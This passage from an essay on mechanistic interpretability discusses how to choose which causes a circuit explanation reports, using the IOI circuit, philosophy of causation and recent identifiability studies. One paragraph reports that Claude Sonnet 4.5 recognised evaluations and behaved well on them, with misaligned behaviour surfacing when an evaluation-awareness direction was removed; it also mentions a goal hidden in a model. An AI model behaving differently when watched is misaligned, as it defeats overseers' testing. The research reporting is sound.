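The manipulation game is also limited because its scores ignore what happened on the occasion in question. The older, simpler measure that Icard and colleagues rejected has the same limit, and the scores coincide with it for two-valued causes. In Quillien and Lucas's game with three urns, the middle urn scores 0.905 and the other two score 0.50, whichever balls the player drew. People favoured the rarest draw in the round where the third ball was black, and the manipulation game can't reproduce that. Harding and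 colleagues point out that sampling alternatives close to the actual round would turn their score into Quillien and Lucas's.

The model also includes a listener who considers why the speaker chose this reply over others. If Alice names the rare cause, Bob can infer that the fire probably needed both causes. Readers of circuit papers can make similar inferences, sometimes wrongly. Someone who sees a circuit of 26 heads with no MLP blocks might reasonably conclude that the blocks don't matter for IOI, although the language model fails the task without them.

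### Four purposes for one circuit

To apply this to a neural network, a researcher has to say what the listener wants to do. Four common purposes would lead to different reports on IOI:

| Purpose | What a component must do to be worth reporting | Candidates in IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the behaviour | Change the behaviour when altered, with few side effects | S-inhibition heads, or the name movers together with their backups |
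| Monitoring for it | Signal reliably that the behaviour is about to occur | Any component that reveals which name the model will output |
| Diagnosing one failure | Account for the difference between this run and a correct one | A head that attended to the wrong name |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Matter under conditions that are likely to come up | The full circuit, including the backup heads |

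The name movers write the answer, but the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. To disable the behaviour by removing heads, an editor therefore has to remove both groups. An editor who can redirect attention could instead edit the S-inhibition heads and leave the name movers in place.

A component can be useful for monitoring without causing the behaviour, as long as it still reflects the model's decision on new text. A criterion that selects only from causally relevant components could therefore leave out the best one to monitor. Someone who wants to step in before the model answers would also prefer an early signal to a slightly more accurate one in the last layer.

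Diagnosis needs the shortest report. If a head that normally attends to the right name attended to the wrong one, and correcting its attention restores the right answer, the report can treat the other 25 heads as background. Prediction needs the longest report, because a component that does nothing on the tested prompts may matter on others. For example, a small change elsewhere in the network could make the model depend on its backup heads.

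### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers once hoped that one localisation would serve several of these purposes. Work on editing facts in language models assumed that finding where a model stores a fact would show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the words that name the fact's subject, restored the activations at one place in the network, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then tried to overwrite the same facts by editing the weights of MLP blocks in different layers.

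The tracing results didn't help identify the best layer to edit. Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing layers where tracing suggested that the model didn't store it. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing was related to success for one kind, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. Restoring an activation shows that information about the fact passes through that point, but not that editing the weights there would override the fact better than editing them elsewhere.

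Later work suggests that localisation can help with editing when it finds the mechanism that retrieves the fact being edited. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that find this mechanism with methods that find components with a large effect on the output. Edits to the retrieval mechanism held up better when the question's format changed, and were harder to undo by further training. Both approaches report causally relevant components, but the retrieval mechanism is more useful to someone who wants a lasting edit.

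For other pairs of purposes too, an explanation that serves one may not serve the other. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) cite cases in which a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, detects a concept accurately, but steering the model along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour. They also cite edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and others that fail when combined.

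Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification, steering and editing require different amounts of detail about how the model represents concepts. A yes-or-no classifier requires only a representation in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. Steering requires the group of dimensions that carries the concept, without other concepts mixed in. Editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual elements within such a group. This would explain why steering can succeed where editing fails, but Joshi and colleagues list the minimum requirements for reliable steering and editing as an open question.

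### Pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had been trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, but changed its approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now recommends choosing a practical goal, trying simple methods first, and measuring progress on a proxy task, which is a test that tracks the goal and can be run on current models. On this view, a component deserves attention if knowing about it helps with the task, even if it leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

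The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising an evaluation, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is difficult to check that such an intervention removes test awareness and doesn't cause the bad behaviour as a side effect.

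Experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the team. These networks are trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret. For much of 2024 the team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the activations for a given number of active features, but it was hard to say how much a small improvement on that measure mattered. Tests on concrete tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on these features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team could not have learned from reconstruction error which of these purposes the method suited.

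A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, researchers can use an explanation to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour, and then try it. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected to the emphasis on planned usefulness, arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. This is a problem for any rule that selects causes by purpose, because people will read a published circuit for purposes its authors never considered, and a report limited to what one task needed may omit what those readers need. The manipulation game covers some unknown purposes, but only those that involve changing the outcome.

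Joshi and colleagues make a different objection, that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if the researcher can rule out internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. In their interpretation, the training data for the sparse autoencoder probes didn't determine which features would carry over to new data, so the probes' failure on new data shouldn't have been a surprise.

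The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Google DeepMind warns against optimising too hard for a proxy, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, and tells researchers to test on different data. Joshi and colleagues add that researchers should work out beforehand which assumptions must hold for the result to carry over. This would help most where researchers can't test on the real target, as with future models. But someone must still check that the assumptions hold for the model in question, which may be as hard as running more tests.

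### Stating what a claim is about

Joshi and colleagues propose that every interpretability claim specify three things. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. The *intervention class* is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well.

What to report about a model's refusal to answer harmful requests depends on what the explanation is for. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable there. This is enough for a monitor on similar inputs, but doesn't show that the layer contributes to refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does contribute under the tested conditions. This is relevant to editing, but doesn't show that an edit will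 work on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training. Someone diagnosing why a jailbreak succeeded on one prompt needs to know which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer may not apply to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues regard claims about what would have happened on a single prompt as the hardest to support. This seems too pessimistic for some of these claims, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what it outputs, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment. Claims about concepts are harder to support, for example that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Many different changes to the activations might count as making the model recognise this, and they may not all have the same effect.

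In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They judged the strength of each claim largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Researchers may use these verbs out of convention, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false conclusions.

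Applied to a patching result on IOI, the proposal might produce a statement like this:

- *Estimand:* the average change in the logit difference between the two names, over a specified set of IOI sentences.
- *Intervention class:* replacing the output of one head at a time with its value from the prompt with the names swapped.
- *Equivalence class:* among others, all accounts of the model that differ only in which components raise both names' logits equally, since the logit difference can't detect those components.

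A reader could use this result to predict which name the model prefers in similar sentences, but would see that the experiment doesn't show whether the model will output a name at all. Someone planning an edit would see that the backup heads could still undo it, because nobody changed any weights or altered two heads at once.

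## Reporting what makes the behaviour stable at least cost

The choice of which causes to cite sometimes hardly depends on the purpose of the person asking. Biologists explain a mammal's sex by its chromosomes and a turtle's by the temperature of the nest, although genes and environment both matter in both animals. Franklin-Hall argues that this difference comes from how the animals develop, not from what biologists want to know. On her account, a good explanation cites the few causes that made the outcome hard to avoid and as little else as possible. If she is right, researchers could select a circuit by a general standard, without first asking how readers will use it.

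### Stability boost and content

Franklin-Hall calls her proposal causal economy. It starts from the complete physical history of an event. Leaving out some influences and describing others more coarsely (a car's speed as "over 30 miles per hour" instead of 35, say) turns this history into a huge number of candidate explanations. The best candidates have the highest ratio of stability boost to content:

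economy = stability boost / content

stability boost = construct stability − baseline stability

The content of an explanation is the number of ways the world might be that it rules out, so a vaguer explanation costs less. The two stabilities come from a thought experiment:

1. Take the world as it was some time before the event and change a few small physical details. Do this in many different ways, and let each altered world unfold.
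2. Count the altered worlds in which the event still happens. This is the baseline stability.
3. Run the same worlds again. Wherever the cited cause would be missing, put it back at the right moment, but leave the other effects of the alteration in place.
4. Count again. This is the construct stability.

The First World War may have had high baseline stability, because a European war could well have broken out without the assassination that triggered it. The asteroid made the extinction of the dinosaurs much more stable, because once it hit, they would have died out even if their grazing patterns or immune systems had been different.

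Background conditions are usually left out of an explanation because they are too stable. Nearly every altered version of a forest contains oxygen, so step 3 rarely has to restore it, and the boost is close to zero. A dropped cigarette is missing from many of the altered forests, and restoring it brings the fire back. In a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, oxygen is the unstable factor, so it belongs in the explanation. The same reasoning applies to the turtle, because an egg elsewhere in the nest would have developed at a different temperature.

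In a made-up example, a behaviour needs two components, A and B. Small alterations leave A intact 99 per cent of the time and, independently, B intact 50 per cent of the time.

| Held fixed | Behaviour survives (per cent) | Boost (points) | Boost per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5 | – | – |
| A | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 99 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| A and B | 100 | 50.5 | 25.25 |

The explanation should cite only B, although the behaviour needs A just as much. If A were as fragile as B, the baseline would be 25 per cent. Fixing one component would then add 25 percentage points, while fixing both would add 75, or 37.5 per component, so the explanation should cite both.

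Franklin-Hall explains a car crash in the second way. An angry driver speeds down a wet lane and hits a barn. No single factor makes the crash stable, so a complete explanation cites them together. A police officer who mentions only the speed gives part of the explanation, and Franklin-Hall accepts that practical context determines which part people give. People's purposes therefore still affect which causes they cite, but they are choosing from far fewer causes.

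When an outcome needs both causes, causal economy favours the less stable one, much as people in the normality experiments favoured the rarer one. When either cause is enough, fixing A or fixing B guarantees the behaviour, so both give the same boost to its stability, however stable each cause is. In such cases, people favoured the more common cause.

Weber's *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (2017) offers a counterexample from protein synthesis. Messenger RNA carries a gene's sequence, and transfer RNAs bring the amino acids that the sequence specifies. Weber argues that causal economy can't explain why biologists single out messenger RNA, because a cell needs both and each gives about the same boost to stability at about the same cost. But the boost also depends on how easily each factor could have been different, and Weber notes that transfer RNAs barely vary across the kingdoms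 of life. If small alterations rarely disturb them, Franklin-Hall can treat them as background, like the oxygen in the forest.

### Holding a circuit fixed

For a neural network, the altered worlds could be altered runs of the model, with edited prompts, noise in the activations or ablated components. Step 3 then becomes a kind of denoising, in which the researcher holds a circuit at its clean values. A patching experiment usually relies on one kind of reference prompt, whereas Franklin-Hall's measure combines the results of many alterations, so no single alternative serves as the contrast.

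Suppose, again with invented figures, that a behaviour survives 20 per cent of the alterations by default:

| Held at clean values | Behaviour survives (per cent) | Boost (points) | Boost per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit of 10 components | 80 | 60 | 6 |
| Circuit of 40 components | 90 | 70 | 1.75 |
| One component | 35 | 15 | 15 |

The 10-component circuit scores better on this ratio than the larger one, because the 30 extra components add only 10 points. The ratio therefore gives a reason to stop at 10, which a curve of faithfulness against size doesn't provide by itself. But the single component scores better than both circuits, even though the behaviour still fails in 65 per cent of runs when the researcher holds that component fixed. This is awkward for an account meant to find the causes that made an event "bound to happen".

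The same result holds for other numbers whenever the boosts from different components add up, because a circuit's ratio is then an average of its members' ratios and can't exceed the highest of them. A circuit's ratio can be higher than its best member's only if the components' joint boost is larger than the sum of their separate boosts, as it is for A and B when both are fragile. Researchers could test for this extra boost. Without it, causal economy would reduce most circuits to one component.

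Counting components is only a stand-in for Franklin-Hall's measure of content. An MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. If the single component in the table is a whole block and the 10 components in the circuit are neurons, counting neurons lowers the block's ratio to about 0.005 and leaves the circuit's at 6. Content also depends on how exactly the explanation describes each component. "This head attends mainly to Mary" rules out far fewer possibilities than a list of the head's exact outputs.

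Once content is measured properly, the statement "the final residual stream favoured Mary over John" should score extremely well, because it has little content and guarantees that Mary gets the higher logit, yet it explains almost nothing. Less can generally go wrong between a later cause and the outcome. Franklin-Hall allows that explanations citing causes at different times can be equally good, but the ratio alone doesn't seem to rule out this trivial one.

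The best explanation for indirect object identification (IOI) would depend on the alterations. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the backup heads make up for most of the loss, so the baseline is already high and there is little room for improvement. When the alteration swaps the second name, restoring the four S-inhibition heads brings back the whole logit difference, so those heads would score well. Heads that handle grammar would count as background and drop out of the explanation, as long as the alterations didn't change the sentence's grammar.

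### Robust sufficiency and specificity

Woodward also values stability, but in the causal relationship rather than the outcome. He calls a relationship invariant to the extent that it holds when other things change. One form of invariance is robust sufficiency, the extent to which a cause can produce the same effect under different conditions. In the case of the malnourished patient who dies of an infection, malnutrition is a robust cause of death because it can kill in combination with any of many infections.

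Robust sufficiency doesn't depend on how common malnutrition is, but a stability boost depends on how easily the cause could have been absent. The two standards can therefore give different results for the forest fire. Many different sparks can ignite dry leaves, so where sparks are common, the leaves are the more robust cause. Under causal economy, the same leaves would count as background if they were nearly certain to be there.

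In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads seem analogous to malnutrition. If the backup heads follow the same signal as the name movers, the S-inhibition heads can produce the answer through either set of heads. Robust sufficiency would then favour the S-inhibition heads, as a group, over any particular name mover.

Neither invariance nor robust sufficiency penalises detail. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's broader theory recommends explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. Causal economy uses the same ratio to choose both the causes and the level of description, because coarser descriptions rule out less.

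In Woodward's sense, a cause is more specific the more finely it controls its effect. Ideally, many different states of the cause match many different states of the effect one to one. A radio's tuning dial is more specific than its power switch, because each position of the dial can select a different station, while the switch only determines whether there is any sound. Weber explains that specificity comes in degrees. Changing the sequence of a messenger RNA could produce a vast number of different proteins. Cutting and rejoining a gene's transcript in different ways can produce far fewer, though still several hundred for some genes.

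The name movers do very well by this standard. Wang and colleagues simulated what each would write if it attended to a single name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. It was in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers were just as specific in the opposite direction, at 98 per cent compared with 12 per cent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads have fewer distinct effects, because they mainly determine which names in the sentence the name movers do not attend to. These differences matter only if the researcher treats each possible name as a different outcome, because no head can be very specific when the only outcomes are "Mary" and "John".

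Specificity alone also admits too many causes. Weber points out that someone could also make almost any protein by holding the messenger RNA fixed and repeatedly exchanging the transfer RNAs. He therefore counts only biologically normal interventions, changes that natural processes could produce and that the organism would survive. A comparable rule for networks might count only activations that the model produces on real text, which would exclude some states created by noise or zero ablation.

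### Simplicity and being hard to vary

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science for a longer list of standards, called explanatory virtues. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, such as accuracy, simplicity and success on data nobody had seen when the explanation was written. Franklin-Hall instead compares explanations that all consist of real causes, to decide which causes to cite.

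Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity:

- *Parsimony* is the number of entities in the explanation.
- *Conciseness* is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.
- *Complexity* is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

They call parsimony "slippery" because it isn't always clear what counts as an entity, and because it counts a very complicated object the same as a simple one. This matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, which are used to find learned features. Suppose one explains an activation with 10 active features out of a possible 1,000, and another does it with 8 out of a million. The second explanation is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features. But naming each feature takes about 10 bits in the first case and 20 in the second, so the first explanation is more concise, at about 100 bits compared with 160. Ayonrinde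 and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features gave a principled way to choose the total number of features, and avoided splitting them needlessly.

Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter predicts one winter a year, but so would the same story about different gods. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons in a way that leaves no such freedom, because changing any detail changes the predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a score:

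score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

The three-step summary of the IOI circuit (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) is simple and hard to vary, because without any one of the steps it no longer predicts the right name. It needs the duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers as classes. Wang and colleagues found that changing the exact list of backup heads made little difference, so that list is easy to vary. There is still a reason to mention the backups, which is that they help the explanation succeed on new data. An account without them would wrongly predict that the behaviour collapses when someone removes the name movers.

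Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, the ability to explain many observations together, and they find circuit explanations weak at it. Unification would favour components that serve several behaviours. Many components may do this, since Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks share most of their components across tasks.

Even with this list of virtues, selection depends on the researchers' purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, but they accept that researchers with different goals will weigh them differently.

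### How much the researcher still chooses

Causal economy has the best claim to independence, because it always combines content and stability in the same way, as a ratio. But both quantities depend on something outside the ratio. Content requires a scheme for dividing up the ways the world might be, and Franklin-Hall is agnostic about whether every rational explainer would have to use the same one. Stability requires a set of nearby worlds, which she introduces only to make sense of how people explain things, without taking a position on whether the set is objective. She also accepts that a stable factor can become relevant when more radical changes are allowed. In the two-component example, a researcher whose alterations disrupted A half the time would report A as well as B, although the network would be the same.

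Values can affect which variations people consider. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe imagines a society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, so that genes for dark skin lead to illiteracy. If racism is 99 per cent certain to persist, the link between the genes and illiteracy holds in nearly all the probable variations. Yet most people resist saying that the genes cause the illiteracy. Knobe's explanation is that people readily think of possibilities they consider good, such as a society without racism, even when they believe them improbable. Woodward replies that whether a relationship is invariant under a given change is an objective matter. He agrees that values influence which changes people attend to, and adds that the concerns of a scientific discipline can too.

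For forest fires, people may agree closely enough about which changes are small, but interpretability researchers have no such agreement about networks. Swapping a name, adding noise and ablating a head are all plausible ways to alter a run.

One way to avoid sampling particular alterations is to prove a result for a whole range of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit patching-robust if it meets this condition on every prompt or image x in a reference set:

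|circuit(x, with the other components at α) − model(x)| ≤ δ, for every α that inputs in region Z can produce

In their tests on vision models, this method gave much stronger guarantees than testing on samples. The condition resembles a construct stability of 100 per cent, and it can likewise leave out stable components. If a component has the same value for every input in Z, leaving it out of the circuit changes nothing, but the circuit might have to include it for a wider Z in which its value varies. The proof covers every alteration within the region, but the researcher chooses the region, the tolerance δ and the level of description.

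The researcher also has to decide what "smallest" means. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six parts, in which several parts cancel each other out:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Parts in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks the circuit | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2 |
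| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees a different kind of stability. It certifies, at a chosen level of confidence, that a component will stay in or out of the circuit as long as the dataset changes by no more than a set number of edits. This makes the selection of components more reproducible, but a circuit can be stable in this sense even if the behaviour it explains is fragile.

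Dividing the boost by the content is also a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score subtracts complexity instead of dividing by it, and subtraction can give a different answer. If each component costs a fixed number of points, the three explanations in the circuit example score:

| Price per component | One component | Circuit of 10 | Circuit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 14.8 | 58 | 62 |
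| 1 point | 14 | 50 | 30 |
| 6 points | 9 | 0 | −170 |

Each explanation scores best at one of these weights on complexity. Measuring accuracy and complexity in bits doesn't settle which weight to use, because the accuracy term grows with the amount of data while the complexity of the explanation stays the same. A researcher who tests more prompts can therefore justify a longer explanation. Using the ratio of accuracy to complexity avoids choosing a weight, but the single component then always scores highest.

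## Whether there is only one set of causes to report

Any rule for choosing causes can end in a tie. Two sets of components of the same size may reproduce a behaviour equally well, leaving a researcher no reason to report one rather than the other. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Several recent studies have asked whether circuits are identifiable, and most have found that they aren't.

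### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran each possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 subnetworks computed XOR without error.

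Knowing which neurons are in a circuit doesn't tell us what they do. A neuron's activations can be sorted into "0" and "1" in several ways, and the neuron computes a different logic gate under each one. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations, or more than 45,000 in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each one under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

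The count of 85 probably includes some trivial differences, since adding one harmless connection to a working subnetwork makes it count as another circuit. But preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models use the same components for a huge number of tasks, so they may be more constrained than a network that only computes XOR. But they are also far larger, and in these experiments larger networks had more explanations.

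### Two circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2 on purpose. Their method learns which edges to keep by minimising a sum of penalties:

loss = task error + λₛ · size + λ꜀ · incompleteness + λₒ · overlap with earlier circuits

The last term pushes each new search away from edges that earlier circuits used. Edges outside the circuit carry zeros, so the circuit has to work without the rest of the model. A circuit gets an IOI sentence right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

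| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2 per cent | 45.8 per cent |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of their combined total. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

The last row of the table is surprising if A and B are independent ways of doing the task. Removing A leaves all of B except the 96 shared edges, and B alone does the task perfectly, yet the remaining model does no better than guessing. Either the shared edges are essential, or the hundreds of remaining edges outside B interfere with it. The first explanation has some support, because when Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 scored over 90 per cent by themselves. The circuits therefore rely on a few of the same edges,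 even though nearly all their other edges differ.

The circuits also differ more when they have to reproduce less of the behaviour, because more circuits can meet a looser requirement. When another search method looked for IOI circuits that only had to get the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6 per cent of their edges. The minimum rose to 34 per cent when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

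Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits with nearly the same effect. If each part of the network adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is a sum, and there are so many possible sums that some must nearly coincide. But with every additional test prompt, two circuits have more numbers to match. The proof treats a model like GPT-2 small as having 156 removable parts, which allows 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With more than 156 numbers to match, counting circuits can't guarantee that any two coincide, even if each pair of numbers only has to fall in the same half of the range. Experiments would have to show whether coincidences are still common.

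### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues shrank the 11-edge core further, to a circuit with three edges. These run from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. This circuit alone scores 86.7 per cent.

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer in the intact model. Its published role suggests how it could produce the right answer here. The three edges preserve what the head copies but not the inputs that determine where it attends, so its attention should spread evenly over the sentence. If it still lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it will lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. The circuit would then favour "Mary" based on how often each name occurs, although in the intact model the same head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

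Cutting any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but cutting any two lowers it to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This is hard to explain, because the edges form a chain and the first cut already breaks it, so the second cut must lower accuracy in some other way.

The paper concludes that none of the three edges is necessary. When the researchers banned all three, their search found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent on the whole IOI task. It did find good circuits when they separated the prompts in which the repeated name comes first from those in which it comes second. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes second, a circuit can get every answer right by choosing the first name in the sentence. The search therefore shows that the model can do each half of the task without those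 edges, but not that it can do the whole task without them.

### Different edges doing the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits that look different also work differently. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four bands, from rarer to more common words, and from a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits.

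In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared on average only about 39 per cent of their combined edges. Yet a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's data as on its own (the ratio of accuracies was between 0.99 and 1.02). Edges that appeared in only one condition helped nearly as much on the other conditions as on the one they came from. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the same procedure distinguished the two mechanisms.

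The size of the shared core depends on how strictly one defines "shared". The table shows how much of the full circuits' accuracy remains with only the edges that appear in all five conditions:

| Pythia model | Accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|
| 70M | 71 per cent |
| 160M | 67 per cent |
| 410M | 53 per cent |
| 1B | 45 per cent |
| 1.4B | 14 per cent |

Including every edge that appears in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99 per cent in all models above 70M. The strict core presumably does badly because it leaves out any step that the model can route in more than one way.

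The circuits also agree more about components than about connections. In the 1.4B model, the strict core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection from its components. They consider this score inflated because keeping every connection adds edges that ACDC never selected. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement disappears if the question is only which heads and MLP blocks matter.

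### Every subset of twelve neurons

Searches can miss alternatives, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose groups of neurons small enough to test completely. In the paper's second study, language models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

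Yavuz then repeated the experiment with all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Often a few neurons were enough, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 change the answer | Questions where two disjoint subsets each do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory. But simple arithmetic would produce the pattern even if the neurons were equally interchangeable in every question. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, and 12 neurons are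 enough for two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six.

Intervening on these neurons can change the intact model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba", but this doesn't show that they produced the answer "Scar". All the subsets come from 12 neurons that Yavuz had already selected for their effects, so there could be further alternatives outside that group.

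### Looking for a backup circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite. They studied how models choose between living and non-living continuations, such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". Using EAP-IG, they found a circuit for this choice in each of four models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen 3 4B. When they repeated the search on different samples, the resulting circuits shared at least 80 per cent of their edges.

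They then deleted the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model for another. The best replacement in any of the four models had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement reached 0.06. Punzo and colleagues conclude that there is no strong compact backup circuit, but they don't rule out redundancy spread across many more connections.

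This result conflicts with the IOI result less than it seems to. In both experiments, deleting a circuit left the model unable to do the task. Chen and colleagues found alternatives by discouraging overlap, which still allowed a new circuit to reuse a few essential edges, whereas Punzo and colleagues deleted every edge of the first circuit. If all routes to an answer pass through the same few connections, the first method should find many circuits and the second should find no working alternative. The connection from the input to the first MLP block is a likely bottleneck. It is one of the three edges in the tiny IOI circuit and ranks among the most important connections for animacy.

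The animacy search also ranked edges by their effects, a method that tends to give the same result each time. High agreement between its runs shows that the ranking is stable, but does not rule out other circuits that would also work.

### What a component could do and what it did

Running a circuit alone shows that it could do the task, but not that it did so in the intact model. In the standard example of this distinction, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another can. If both rocks had hit at the same moment, it would have been overdetermination, in which each cause is sufficient and both act.

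The obvious test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails this test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* deals with the problem by adding variables for whose rock actually hits:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws, and Suzy does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy hits, or Billy hits

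Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition that goes with this model. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X really had the values x, and the outcome really happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W such that, with W held at the values it actually had, changing X to some other value x′ prevents the outcome.
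3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies it by holding "Billy hits" at its actual value, which is no:

| Change | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw | No | Yes | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's miss stays fixed | No | No | Stays whole |
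| Billy doesn't throw | Yes | No | Shatters |

The third row makes Suzy's throw a cause. There is no such row for Billy, because Suzy's rock hits no matter what he does. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes him as only the "back-up" cause.

The result depends on which variables the model contains. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that, if the model records only who threw, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy, and an earlier version of the definition counts both throws as causes. Under Halpern's 2015 version, only the two throws together count as a cause in that model.

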